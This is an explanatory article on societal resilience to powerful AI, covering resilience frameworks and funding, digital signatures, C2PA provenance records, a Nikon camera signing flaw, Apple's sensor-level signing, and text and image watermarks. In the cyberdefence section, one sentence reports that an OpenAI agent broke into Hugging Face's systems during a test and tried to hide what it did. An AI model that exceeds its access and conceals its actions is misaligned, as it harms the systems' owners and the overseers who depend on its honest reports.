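# Societal resilience to powerful AI: authentication, provenance, hardening, outside checks and human fallback

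## What societal resilience to AI means and why it is pursued

Societal resilience to AI is a society's ability to resist harm from very capable AI systems, keep critical functions running when some harm gets through, recover, and become less vulnerable to the next shock. The harm may come from misuse, as when criminals use an AI model to break into a company's computers, or from failure, as when a system that people rely on stops working or makes bad decisions. Work on resilience mostly leaves the AI system as it is and changes the things around it, such as logins, software, backup arrangements, reporting rules and staff habits.

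The term "resilience" came from ecology, where it described how well a system absorbs change and holds together. Social scientists later applied it to communities after disasters, and its use for AI is recent. Governments commissioned the *International AI Safety Report*, a review of the science, after a 2023 summit at Bletchley Park in England. Its second edition has a section on resilience (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). The Singapore Consensus, a research agenda with more than 100 contributors, followed five months later. It made resilience one of four main headings, beside risk assessment, development and control, because growing numbers of misuse and malfunction incidents had shown that prevention alone was not enough (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026).

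### Four functions, and one hospital

In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues sort resilience measures by what they do. Resistance makes a shock less likely or less severe. Absorption keeps critical functions going while the shock lasts, recovery restores normal service, and adaptation changes the system so that the next shock does less damage. One measure can do several of these things.

Suppose a criminal group uses an AI model to write convincing emails to hospital staff, hoping to get a password and install ransomware, software that locks an organisation's files until somebody pays. The hospital resists by asking for a second proof of identity at every login and by looking for flaws in its own software before outsiders find them. If the group gets in anyway, the hospital can absorb the attack because its technicians have split the network into segments, so an infection in the billing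 office does not reach intensive care. Infected machines shut down automatically, and backup systems take over the urgent work. The hospital recovers without paying the ransom by rebuilding the locked systems from copies kept offline, where the ransomware could not reach them. Hospitals adapt when the one attacked reports it to a body that can warn the others, and insurers or regulators give all of them a reason to close the same gap.

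The safety report lists these measures for AI-enabled cyberattacks, but none of them is specific to AI, and the report's examples come from precedents that didn't involve AI. This hardly matters for a single hospital, because its login page treats a stolen password the same way whether a person or an AI wrote the phishing email. It matters more if AI lets one group attack fifty hospitals in a week, because the neighbouring hospital that would have taken the ambulances may be down as well. Similar dependence slowed recovery after Hurricane Sandy struck New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still delayed because road and rail problems kept airline employees from getting to work.

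### Changing the AI or changing what surrounds it

The four functions are ordered by time. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) instead groups measures by where they act in a chain of causes. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm leads to a wider impact. The paper uses the term "capability-modifying" for measures that act on development or spread, such as training a model to refuse certain requests or releasing it in stages. Measures that act later in the chain are adaptation, which comes in three kinds. Avoidance makes the dangerous use harder or more costly. Defence keeps the use from causing the initial harm. Remedy limits the wider impact once the initial harm has happened.

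Their running example is a criminal who sends tailored phishing emails to an arms manufacturer to steal designs and sell them abroad. The company can practise avoidance by making its employees' names and contact details hard to find. It can defend itself by training staff to spot such emails and by letting very few people open the most sensitive files, and only with a colleague's approval. As a remedy, it can plant false documents among the real ones so that the foreign buyer does not know which to trust. In the hospital's case, the second login check is a defence and the offline copies are a remedy.

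Bernardi and colleagues compare the division with climate policy, where cutting emissions tackles the source and adaptation reduces the damage from whatever warming occurs. They also give reasons to expect the balance to move towards adaptation. One is that reaching a given level of capability keeps getting cheaper. Training GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, took an estimated $4.6 million or more in computing. Two years later the company Mosaic offered the same performance for a tenth of that, and by 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. A rule against a fixed level of capability must therefore cover more and smaller developers over time, someday perhaps private individuals, which they consider impractical and undesirable. Safeguards inside models also fail, because anyone who holds a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained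 model, can cheaply train the safeguards away. Restriction also blocks legitimate uses, since removing a model's knowledge of virology to thwart terrorists also stops it from helping medical students with the subject.

Those cost figures end in 2024 and are for a model that was already old. A better measure is how long a capability stays exclusive to the leading companies. In the Singapore Consensus, Bengio and colleagues estimate that open-weight models, which anyone can download, trail the leading closed models by 3 to 12 months on common benchmarks, depending on the capability. If the same is true of dangerous capabilities, those that a leading company withholds today will be available in free, downloadable models in about a year.

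The conclusion holds up fairly well, though for a different reason than the one the 2024 paper stressed. Small actors did not need to train their own models, because better-funded developers published weights that anyone could download. A government that could bind those developers would still have some control, even if they are in several countries and nobody can recall a published model. Keeping dangerous material out of the training data also still helps, because it is currently the hardest safeguard to remove afterwards. This evidence suggests that restriction delays access by months. The delay is useful if someone uses the time, and Bernardi and colleagues recommend staged release for that purpose. They also accept that limits on the most advanced systems at any given time may stay workable for longer.

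### Who carries the burden

Simons, Saeri and colleagues (2026) point out in *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* that technology companies have adopted the word "resilience" in publicity and in arguments against regulation. They describe the objection this raises, which is that talk of resilience lets the companies that create a risk pass responsibility to the schools, hospitals and utilities that must live with it, and presents the technology's arrival as inevitable.

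Their own reply is to assess how a company that deploys AI agents (systems that plan and carry out tasks with software tools) strengthens or weakens everyone else's resilience. The assessment covers, for example, whether the company gives customers the means to notice a failure and step in, and whether it restricts use in critical services. They tried the method on Microsoft's public documents. This reply is useful but a little weak, since the result depends on what a company chooses to publish and obliges nobody to act. A firmer answer is that resilience policy can include making the developer pay. In the safety report, Bengio and colleagues observe that developers bear only part of the potential cost of the risks they create, and discuss liability and insurance among the ways to change that.

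*Resilience in the age of AI*, an essay by Zaremba, appears on the site of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit tied to the company OpenAI. It compares AI with electricity, which became safe through insulated wires, breakers, wiring codes and independent testing laboratories. Wiring codes put duties on the people who installed the equipment, rather than relying only on householders to be careful.

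The charge of fatalism is easier to answer. Bernardi and colleagues take the spread of AI as given in order to study what else could reduce the damage. This does not mean they oppose limits on AI, just as an engineer who designs crash barriers need not oppose speed limits. Whether spending on resilience weakens a government's will to regulate is a separate political question.

Defensive AI poses the harder problem because a model that finds software flaws for the owner to repair will also find them for an attacker. The safety report cites research suggesting that in biosecurity the attacker already has the advantage and that AI may widen it. The usual reply is that the leading systems are ahead of the widely available ones, so companies can equip defenders first and let them make repairs before attackers catch up. In September 2026 OpenAI acted on this reasoning with *Daybreak for Frontline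 Defenders*, a programme of subsidised cybersecurity tools, training and technical help that it valued at $1 billion. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026), the offer goes initially to American water utilities, grid operators, state and local governments, community banks and nonprofits.

The reply holds only if defenders repair their systems faster than the tools spread. A small water utility may struggle to do this with one or two technicians and equipment it cannot switch off to update. The reply also depends on developers keeping their strongest systems contained. The Straits Times noted that two months before the programme began, one of OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an open-source AI platform, during a test and tried to hide what it did.

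### Hashes, keys, signatures and certificates

Some defences depend much less on whether the attacker or the defender has the better AI model. An attacker cannot forge a digital signature just by making emails or fake videos more persuasive. The attacker must steal the signing key, trick its owner into signing, or break the cryptography.

The starting point is a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. SHA-256, a common hash function, gives 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. The same file always gives the same hash, but moving one comma changes the hash completely. Nobody has published a practical way to make two different files with the same SHA-256 hash. A hospital that records the hash of tonight's backup can therefore check next month that the backup hasn't changed. But a hash doesn't show who made the file, and an intruder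 who can replace both the file and the recorded hash will pass the check.

A key pair closes that gap with two mathematically linked keys, a secret one that the owner keeps and a public one that anyone can have. To sign a file, the owner hashes it and combines the hash with the secret key to produce the signature. The recipient hashes the file again and uses the public key to check the new hash against the signature.

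RSA, an old signature scheme still in wide use, can be illustrated with small numbers. Suppose the public key is the pair n = 33 and e = 3, the secret key is d = 7, and the file's hash is 4. The signer calculates 4⁷ = 16,384 and divides by 33, and the remainder, 16, is the signature. The recipient calculates 16³ = 4,096, divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, which matches the hash. If someone had altered the file so that its hash became 5, the two would not match. A forger needs d, which anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can calculate. Real keys use an n of more than 600 digits, and real schemes add padding to the hash, but their security still depends on n being hard to factor.

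The recipient also has to know whose public key it is. A certificate is a statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular name until a particular date, signed by a certificate authority, an organisation that vouches for keys. The recipient checks that signature with the authority's public key. A higher authority may vouch for that key, and the chain ends at a key that the maker of the browser or operating system built in.

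If a thief steals a secret key, the authority has to revoke the certificate, which ends its validity early. It does this by adding the certificate to a public list or by answering "revoked" when software checks. Revocation is the weak point because it relies on software to check, and some programs proceed even if they get no answer. Signatures made before the theft may still be good, but the recipient needs a trustworthy timestamp to tell them from the thief's. Even a valid signature shows only which key signed the data and that the data has not changed since, so a signed statement can still be false.

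### Evidence and money

Cryptographers have spent decades attacking these schemes in public. Most resilience measures have not been tested this way, at least against AI. Bengio and colleagues concluded in February 2026 that there is little concrete evidence on whether the measures work in an AI context. They rate cybersecurity incident response as relatively mature and the detection of AI-generated content as nascent. Evidence is scarce partly because nobody knows well which AI risks are most likely or most severe, which makes measures hard to design and even harder to test. Research on disasters, climate and health suggests that preparation reduces vulnerability and improves recovery, which is a reason to expect some benefit from preparing for AI, though the size of that benefit is unknown.

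Known spending on resilience is small compared with spending on AI itself. Resilience pledges include $50 million from OpenAI and $10 million from Anthropic, while private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion in 2024. A further $500 billion over four years was promised for data centres and other infrastructure under OpenAI's Stargate project.

The largest pledge on their list was $25 billion from the OpenAI Foundation. It covers both life sciences and resilience over an unspecified number of years, and Zaremba doesn't say how much goes to each. Around the start of June 2026, he reported that the Foundation was finalising more than $130 million in resilience grants, about a thousandth of what the Stargate pledge implies for a single year. The grants cover biological threats, cybersecurity, the safety of AI models and the effects of AI on young people. Some of the model-safety work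 would count as capability modification in Bernardi's scheme. On 1 October the Foundation's home page still linked to Zaremba's essay as the programme's latest news.

Public money is scarcer. The UK AI Security Institute's *20 Systemic Safety Grant Awardees Announced* lists 20 seed grants of up to £200,000 each, or at most £4 million in total, for work on protecting infrastructure and other societal systems. Ministers had offered up to £8.5 million when they launched the programme in May 2024, according to Computer Weekly's *UK government announces £8.5m in grants for AI safety research*. By comparison, the institute's first round of grants for alignment research, which aims to make AI systems behave as people intend, came to £27 million from several governments and companies (Cummings, 2026, *UK AI Safety Institute Awards £27M to 60 Alignment Research Projects*).

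OpenAI's $1 billion for cyberdefence is far below the Foundation's $25 billion pledge, but it looks much bigger than any of these rounds of grants. However, the $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's own products, and credit counted at list price may cost the seller less than its stated value. Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* says OpenAI wants customers to use the credit within six months. The totals also leave out a great deal of spending that makes society more resilient to AI but isn't recorded as such, as when a hospital buys offline storage from its ordinary computer budget.

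### Measuring a country's resilience

Since money and tests are poor measures of a society's resilience, some researchers have tried to assess it directly. Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues (2025), in *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework*, borrow a method from disaster planning. They divide the assessment into vulnerability (the background conditions that expose a society to harm), coping capacity (the means to respond and recover immediately after a shock) and adaptive capacity (longer-term measures that make harm rarer or milder). They look for already published indicators of each.

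Gandhi and colleagues tested their framework on Australia, covering cyberattacks and chemical and biological attacks. They found that 30.5% of Australian businesses with ten or more employees had suffered a cyber incident, against an average of 19.53% in the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies. An international index placed Australia in its top tier for cybersecurity, yet only 15% of government entities met the required security practices in 2024, so either of these two measures alone would be misleading. Gandhi and colleagues gave no overall score and said that without a baseline or figures for other countries, they could not tell whether Australia's resilience was adequate. Some of the proxies are also loose. For example, the number of software developers on the code-sharing site GitHub stands in for the number of cybersecurity professionals. The framework is better at finding gaps,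 such as the lack of any requirement to screen orders for synthetic DNA, than at grading a country.

### How far each kind of evidence reaches

An indicator can measure how many agencies follow a practice, but a randomised trial gives the best evidence of whether the practice prevents harm. For example, researchers can randomly choose which employees receive anti-phishing training, then send everyone the same fake email. If the groups' results differ by more than chance would explain, the researchers can attribute the difference to the training. This evidence is strong, but it applies only to that training, those employees and those emails. It does not test whether the training works against tactics attackers adopt later. Researchers also cannot run such a trial on how countries cope with a power failure, because they cannot randomly assign countries to have one.

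A natural experiment uses a difference that researchers did not create. For example, if one state requires its hospitals to report attacks from January and its neighbour waits a year, researchers can compare the two before and after. The comparison supports a causal claim to the extent that both states would otherwise have followed the same trend. Researchers can make that assumption plausible, for instance with several years of earlier data, but they cannot prove it.

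A deployment audit counts what is in place, such as how many agencies keep offline backups and how many of those backups a technician can restore. An audit is better than any trial at showing that a measure is missing or broken. Australia's 15% figure is this kind of count, and it does not show whether the agencies that comply suffer less harm.

Case reports are the most common evidence about AI and the easiest to read too much into. Google, for example, reported that its AI agent Big Sleep had foiled an attempt to exploit a software flaw in 2025. If the account is right, it shows that an AI agent can do this, but not how often. Case reports also leave out many successes, since a hospital whose defences held seldom writes one. Still, one well-documented case is enough to refute a claim that a safeguard never fails. It may also be the only record of how one failure led to the next, as with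 the airline employees stranded after Hurricane Sandy.

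## Signed records of where images, video and audio came from

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard, also called C2PA, that applies the signatures and certificates described above to media files. The standard sets out how to attach a signed record of provenance to a file, meaning where the file came from and how people changed it. The public usually sees these records under the name Content Credentials. The standard covers photographs, video, audio and PDF documents. Six organisations, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, founded the coalition in 2021, and hundreds have joined since.

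### One photograph, from lens to screen

Suppose a press photographer uses a C2PA camera to photograph a missile fragment outside a school. The camera hashes the image and writes a manifest, a set of statements about details such as the camera model, the time and perhaps the location. The manifest includes the hash, which ties it to that image. The camera signs the manifest with a secret key, adds the certificate for the matching public key, and saves the signed manifest and certificate in the image file.

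An editor at the newspaper crops and brightens the picture. The camera's hash no longer matches the picture, so the editing software writes a second manifest with a new hash, a list of the edits and a reference to the first manifest, which stays in the file. The software signs the second manifest with its own key. When the newspaper publishes the picture, its system adds a third manifest and the newspaper's signature.

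The reader's software first hashes the picture and compares the result with the hash in the newest manifest. A mismatch means the file has changed since the newspaper signed it. The software then checks the newspaper's signature, followed by the two older ones, to make sure nobody has rewritten the earlier statements. It also checks that the signers' certificate authorities are on its trust list, the list of authorities it accepts. Without this check the others prove little, because anyone can make a key pair, write a certificate in the name of a famous camera maker and produce a manifest with valid hashes and signatures.

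The chain has a less obvious gap at the editing step. The reader has only the cropped picture, so the reader's software cannot recompute the hash of the original. It can confirm that the camera signed some image and that the editing software recorded a crop and a change of brightness. But the reader has to trust that the editing software started from that image and made only the changes it listed. A newspaper that keeps the original file can settle a dispute by producing it.

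Even a perfect chain of signed records doesn't prove that a photograph's caption is true. *Holding the Line* (Schellmann, Hwang and colleagues, 2026), a Princeton report that grew out of a workshop of journalists, researchers and technologists, discusses a real news photograph of a missile fragment at a school. A C2PA record could have shown which camera took the photograph and how it was edited, but reporters at The New York Times still had to ask experts whether the fragment came from an Iranian missile. Someone could also have carried the fragment to the school, and the camera would have signed the photograph in the same way.

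### Where the record gets lost

Schellmann and colleagues also describe how an unnamed news organisation tried to keep manifests intact from camera to reader. The software that brought pictures into the newsroom stripped the manifests, and the organisation had to persuade the supplier to fix it. Then the archive's supplier moved to a cloud-based product, and staff thought the manifests had gone again until more testing showed they were still there. By July 2026 the manifests survived inside the organisation but still did not reach the public, because the content management system that publishes the web pages did not support C2PA.

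This is one organisation's account, and it doesn't establish how common each fault is. It shows that a single program can break the record even if all the others preserve it, and that any supplier can cause a new break by changing a product. Television footage passes through more systems. Kodera (2026), in the Japanese article *ウクライナで拡散するAI偽情報* ("AI disinformation spreading in Ukraine"), notes that asset managers, video servers and encoders inside a station would all need to support the standard. Adobe Premiere supports it, but the specialised programs that news editors use do not. Kodera lists several tasks for broadcasters, including writing C2PA into purchasing requirements and measuring what share of records survive the workflow.

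Social media platforms also lose the record, and they reach a much larger audience. For *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025), The Washington Post made a clip with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, confirmed that the file carried a record naming OpenAI as the issuer, and posted it on eight platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the record. Only YouTube warned viewers, and they had to open the video's description to see the warning. Google, Meta and Microsoft, which own several of the most widely used platforms, sit on C2PA's steering committee.

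One clip is decent evidence that a platform strips records by default, since its software probably handles most uploads the same way. But one clip isn't enough to estimate a rate, and it doesn't show how often platforms read a record, add their own label and then discard the record. Such a label at least gives the viewer some information.

In autumn 2025, Indicator, a publication that investigates digital deception, ran its first audit of how platforms label AI-generated content. Over three weeks, it published 516 posts with AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate for images, at 55%. TikTok labelled only videos from its own AI tool, while Google and Meta regularly failed to label content from their own generators. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helped to build C2PA, told Indicator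 that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally.

Indicator repeated the audit in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% of what they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images. Indicator found that every platform except Instagram had improved since the autumn, and that Google's tools were attaching C2PA records more consistently.

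Some of the failures have technical causes. IPTC, the standards body for the news industry, explained that Meta's generator marked its images in an older metadata field, which Instagram read for some images and LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not read. Pinterest detected the C2PA records in OpenAI's images but missed those in Google's. According to YouTube's help pages, a C2PA record triggers the AI disclosure when it indicates that the entire video is AI-made, so a real video with one AI-generated scene would have to be labeled another way, such as by the creator's own declaration.

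These percentages probably overstate how well the system works. Indicator tested generators whose makers had promised to mark their output and platforms that had promised to label it, but a fraudster will pick a tool that marks nothing. The Post found that even OpenAI offered software developers a version of Sora that attached no C2PA record. However, both audits came before labelling rules that were due to take effect in California and the European Union in summer 2026, so they don't measure the effect of a legal duty.

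None of the three tests followed a signed photograph from a real camera. Stripping causes a different problem for these photographs, because when platforms remove most records, a missing record is almost no evidence that a photograph is fake. Suppose, for illustration, that one photograph in ten on a platform is fake, no fakes carry a valid record, and 5% of genuine photographs do. A viewer who finds no record should then raise the chance of a fake only from 10% to about 10.5%. A valid record would still be strong evidence that a photograph is genuine, so C2PA can help honest photographers even while platforms strip most records.

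One fix is to embed an invisible watermark in the picture that software can use to find a stored copy of the manifest. This helps only if the watermark survives and the platform or the viewer looks for it.

### The camera that signed a flying pug

A false record is worse than a lost one because people have a reason to believe it. On 27 August 2025, Nikon released new firmware (the software built into a camera) that made the Z6III its first product to support the company's C2PA service. Nikon aimed the service at media organisations and others who need a high level of trust in their work.

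Eight days later, PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* (2025) reported that Adam Horshack, an owner of the camera, had made it sign a picture it had not taken. He inserted a memory card holding an unsigned image from another camera, then used the Z6III's multiple-exposure mode to overlay that image with a black frame shot with the lens cap on. He had set the overlay to keep the lighter of the two frames at each point, so the black frame contributed nothing. The Z6III signed the result, and the picture passed the public verification tool of the Content Authenticity Initiative, a group that promotes the standard.

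After his first picture, which could have been dismissed as a photo of a screen, Horshack used AI to generate an image of a pug flying an aeroplane, converted it to Nikon's raw format and passed it through the same mode. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) describes the result as a one-to-one digital copy of the AI image, with a valid signature from the camera.

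The fault was in the Nikon camera's firmware, which let the camera sign material from elsewhere. The signature correctly showed that the camera had signed the file, and nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. Nikon suspended the service the day after the first report, but PetaPixel pointed out that this only stopped new users from installing certificates. Cameras that already had one could still sign files. Nikon then emailed registered users to say it would revoke all the certificates it had issued, and Nikon Rumors published the email in *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

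Revoking everything also hurt the owners who had used the camera honestly. When a signing key is stolen, a trustworthy timestamp can keep signatures made before the theft valid. But this fault had been in the firmware since release, so there was no earlier period whose signatures could be trusted. Revocation also works only if the checking software looks for it. heise's *Photo news* reported that other verification sites kept accepting the faked images, and it agreed with PetaPixel that Nikon could not solve the problem alone.

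Each site that checks photographs chooses which certificate authorities to accept and whether to check for revoked certificates, so the same photograph can fail on one site and pass on another. The maker of a web browser can drop a bad authority for all its users with one update, but a photograph passes through programs from many companies. A forger therefore needs only one popular viewer that has a weak trust list or doesn't check for revoked certificates.

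### Who signs now, and why Apple went its own way

Support for signed records is further along in cameras than in the software that handles their files. PhotoWorkout's *The iPhone Is Getting a ‘This Is Real’ Button in iOS 27*, a photography blog's article from August 2026, lists Leica, Sony, Nikon, Canon and Google's Pixel 10 phone among the adopters of C2PA. Kodera reports that more of the still photographs reaching broadcasters now carry records. In 2025, Sony's PXW-Z300 became the first camcorder to support the standard, and Sony has since added video signing to some of its other cameras. YouTube has had a "captured with a camera" label since 2024, but PetaPixel's *YouTube’s New Content Credentials Point Toward a More Transparent Future* (2024) explained that it works only if the creator used a supported camera or app.

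Kodera, writing after a provenance conference in Tokyo in October 2026, argues that people first expected C2PA to expose fakes, but that its practical task has turned out to be signing what is real. One of his main examples is wartime Ukraine, where the public broadcaster has had to contend with disinformation. Human rights workers had reached a similar view much earlier. Sam Gregory is executive director of WITNESS, which has spent years working on video as evidence of abuses. In *Will Apple’s ‘Reference Image’ Feature Help Defend Against AI Manipulation?*, Gregory (2026) recalls that he and his colleagues began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from places like Syria as false.

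Apple entered this field in September 2026 with Reference Image, a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that does not use C2PA. Its engineers wrote that standards such as C2PA help but remain vulnerable to compromise (Mendes, 2026, *Apple explains how the iPhone 18 Pro’s new Reference Image camera mode works*). They therefore moved the signature as close as possible to the point where the camera captures light.

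As Gregory explains the process, each image sensor generates its own key in the factory and never releases the secret half. When the photographer switches to the new mode, the sensor restarts in a strict state in which it changes no pixels, and it signs the raw data before they leave the hardware. The phone's security chip signs details such as zoom and exposure. Timestamps from before and after the shot show when it was taken, to within 15 minutes at most according to MacTechNews' *Nachweislich echte Fotos*. Apple compares this signed bundle to a film negative. If the photographer later chooses to develop it, the phone sends it to Apple's servers, which check that the sensor and phone belong together, turn the raw data into a viewable picture with as little processing as possible, and sign that picture with Apple's own key. The Photos app then shows the signed picture next to the ordinary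 version, so anything the photographer erased from the ordinary version is still visible in the signed one.

Horshack's trick should fail against this design, because a file on a memory card never passes through the sensor. But someone could still photograph a fake image on a screen, an objection developers raised soon after Apple published the design, according to InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026). Apple also runs a private AI model over the raw data to detect images that its sensors could not physically have produced, and it can revoke all the images from a suspicious sensor. Gregory, whom Apple briefed before the launch, notes that the company's technical paper does not specify whether this model checks for photographed screens. Sony addresses photographed screens more directly. Its Camera Verify service, which began in beta, adds depth data to show that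 the camera faced a three-dimensional scene, according to Digital Camera World's *Thank you, Sony! Camera Verify combats fake photos with 3D image authentication*. The depth data would reveal a flat screen, but a staged scene has real depth and would pass both systems.

Apple's design is stronger at the moment of capture but does less afterwards. It gives the viewer an untouched picture for comparison, whereas a C2PA chain can also list who edited the published version and how. Apple's design also covers few photographs so far, because the mode is optional and requires the main camera of Apple's most expensive phones. At launch it was unavailable in China, and people in the European Union could view reference images but not take them, according to iClarified's *Apple Reference Image Creates a Verifiable 'Digital Negative'* (2026). The tools that Apple (2026) announced for outside developers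 run on its own operating systems. A picture desk that receives photographs from iPhones, Sony cameras and Pixel phones will therefore need two kinds of check for some time.

### The photographer's safety

Signed provenance records can make a photograph more credible, but they can also make the photographer easier to find. Anyone who has the file can normally read its C2PA manifest. Schellmann and colleagues warn that a published manifest could reveal the location of a reporter or an anonymous source, and that publishing the whole record might break privacy law in some countries. An authoritarian government could also use data about the camera to track a reporter from one picture to the next. Leaving out the reporter's name would not prevent this, because once the police connected one picture to the reporter, they could connect the others too.

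For that reason, Gregory considers it a basic requirement that trust in an image not depend on the photographer's identity. He has worked on the guiding principles for C2PA and on its study of possible harms. The standard doesn't require photographers to give a name or location. It also lets a later signer, such as a newspaper, remove a sensitive statement from an earlier manifest and record that something is missing. This can protect a source from the newspaper's readers, but a border guard who takes the memory card would still have the original file.

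Apple puts the same signature on every finished reference image so that a reader can't tell one phone's pictures from another's. The system does not collect location data to verify the picture. MacTechNews reports that the servers keep no copy, that Apple says it cannot see the images, and that people who check a picture do not reveal their identity to Apple.

This is better than a public serial number, but the photographer has to trust Apple's cloud, which the developers also complained about, according to InfoQ. Apple can revoke all the images from one sensor, which implies that something in the system can still connect an image with its sensor, even if readers can't. The undeveloped negative, which is specific to the device, stays on the phone until the owner develops it, and then for up to 30 days among the deleted photos.

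Some news organisations avoid the problem by sending photographers into hostile places with cameras that do not support C2PA. These photographers' pictures appear without signed records beside the signed work of colleagues in safer places. Pictures from freelancers and witnesses who never had a C2PA camera also lack these records.

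## Watermarks and detectors for AI-generated content

A watermark is a pattern in the content itself, in the choice of words or the pixel values. The company that runs the AI model adds the pattern, and software can look for it later. Because the pattern is part of the content, it stays there when someone copies it. A signed record is lost when a platform strips it from a file, and text copied from a chat window has no file to hold one.

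### Counting green words

The text watermark that Kirchenbauer and colleagues published in 2023 is the easiest to understand. Newer methods have overtaken it but still use the same kind of statistical test. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random using those probabilities. In the 2023 method, the software first hashes a secret key together with the preceding text and uses the result to split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. It then makes the green tokens slightly more likely before the draw. The split changes at every step, so the text reads like ordinary prose but contains more green tokens than chance would produce.

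Anyone who has the key can recreate each split and count the green tokens. Call the number of tokens T, the green share of the vocabulary γ and the number of green tokens g. A person writing without the key will hit a green token about γ of the time, so the expected count is γT, with a standard deviation of √(Tγ(1 − γ)). The test measures how many standard deviations the real count lies above the expected one:

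z = (g − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose a text has 200 tokens, half the vocabulary is green at each step, and 140 of the tokens are green. A human text would have about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of √50, or 7.07, so z is 40 / 7.07, or about 5.7. About eight in a billion human texts would have a count this high by chance.

The tester has to choose a threshold for z. At a threshold of 4, a human text has about a 0.003% chance of setting off a false alarm, so a platform that scanned a billion human texts would wrongly flag about 32,000 of them. Raising the threshold to 5 would cut that to about 290, but the test would miss more short watermarked passages. If 70% of the tokens are green, as in the example, a 50-token passage scores only 2.8 and passes as human at either threshold.

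These figures also assume that the colour of each token in a human text is independent of the others, which is false when text repeats. A slogan that appears ten times gets the same colours each time, so a detector that counts every appearance treats one chance result as ten independent ones.

Some text can hardly be watermarked because it leaves little choice of words. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work. After "Principia", the next word has to be "Mathematica", whichever list it is on. Factual prose and computer code have many such points, so they carry a weaker watermark than an essay of the same length.

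### How SynthID marks text and images

The green list changes the model's probabilities, which can push it towards a slightly worse word. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) introduced Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text, which avoids this by changing only where the randomness comes from. SynthID is a family of watermarks that also covers images, video and audio.

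The text version runs a knockout tournament to choose each token. In an example from Raschka (2026), the sentence so far is "The weather today is cold and", and the model gives "grey" a probability of 50%, "overcast" 30%, "gloomy" 15% and "cloudy" 5%. The secret key and the preceding words determine three bits for each candidate, one for each round. "Grey" gets 1, 0, 1, "overcast" gets 0, 1, 0, "gloomy" gets 0, 0, 1 and "cloudy" gets 1, 0, 0.

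The software draws eight entrants using the model's probabilities, so likely words usually enter several times. Suppose the first four pairs are grey and overcast, grey and gloomy, overcast and grey, and overcast and cloudy. The word with the higher first bit wins each pair, which leaves three greys and a cloudy. In the second round, grey meets grey, and the other grey meets cloudy. Grey and cloudy both have a second bit of 0, so the software chooses between them at random. Suppose it chooses cloudy. In the final, grey beats cloudy on the third bit.

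Different preceding words would give different bits, and "overcast" might win. Averaged over many contexts, each word still appears with the probability the model gave it. But the winning words have more 1s than expected by chance, and the detector measures this surplus. Blopig's *Claude now watermarks its text*, a post on a research group's blog, explains that the detector recalculates every bit and compares the average with one half. With three rounds and 200 tokens there are 600 bits, and about 300 of them should be 1s in a human text. A text with 360 1s has a z-score of 4.9, using the green-list formula with 600 in place of T.

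Google tested whether watermarking affects quality by serving watermarked answers to some Gemini users. Over roughly 20 million responses, the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings showed no significant difference. That is good evidence about ordinary conversations, though an average could hide a loss in some rare, exacting task. Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist whose 2022 proposal started this family of watermarks, gives a reason to expect little loss there either. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking*, he argues that even without a watermark, a model's answer is already one random pick from an enormous number of about equally good ones.

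Images have no sequence of words to choose, so they need a different method. SynthID's encoder makes changes to the image that are too small to see, and a matching decoder looks for them. According to *Explaining SynthID* (Rijo, 2026), Google designed the mark to survive cropping, compression, filters and screenshots. This robustness makes the test less transparent. A text watermark's false-alarm rate can be calculated, at least roughly, like the odds of a series of coin tosses, but an image decoder's rate has to be measured on a large and varied collection of unmarked pictures.

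### Detectors that have no key

Other detectors look for signs of AI in content that may have no watermark. Their developers train a classifier on examples of human and AI work, and it learns which features are more common in each. In text, these include recurring phrasings, such as the word "quietly", which Anthropic admits AI models use often. McCoubrey (2026) reports in *The week AI started tagging itself* that the newsletter platform Substack now has a "Scan for AI text" button, powered by the detection company Pangram.

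A detector trained on examples of AI-generated content needs no cooperation from the AI company, so it is the only option when a model's output has no watermark. But it is trained on the output of particular models. When a developer releases a new model, or a user asks for an unusual style, the features the detector relies on may be missing. Its makers then have to collect new examples and retrain it. Anthropic's list of current models includes three versions of Claude Fable 5, and a detector that scores well on the first might not do so on the third.

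A detector's advertised accuracy applies only to the generators, languages and kinds of writing it was tested on. Laboratory tests also tend to use unaltered files, while the files people check in practice have often been shortened, compressed or mixed with human work.

A classifier's false alarms are also spread less evenly across writers than a watermark test's. A human writer triggers a watermark test by chance, so their next essay will probably pass. But a writer whose natural style resembles the classifier's AI examples may be flagged repeatedly. Early detectors were known for this fault and wrongly flagged many people writing in English as a second language.

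### Editing, forgery and models that leave no mark

OpenAI has published some of the few figures for a text watermark in commercial use. Its method, textGrain, detected about 80% of 200-token passages when OpenAI set the threshold to allow 1% false alarms, and 17% after a quarter of the words were changed (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*).

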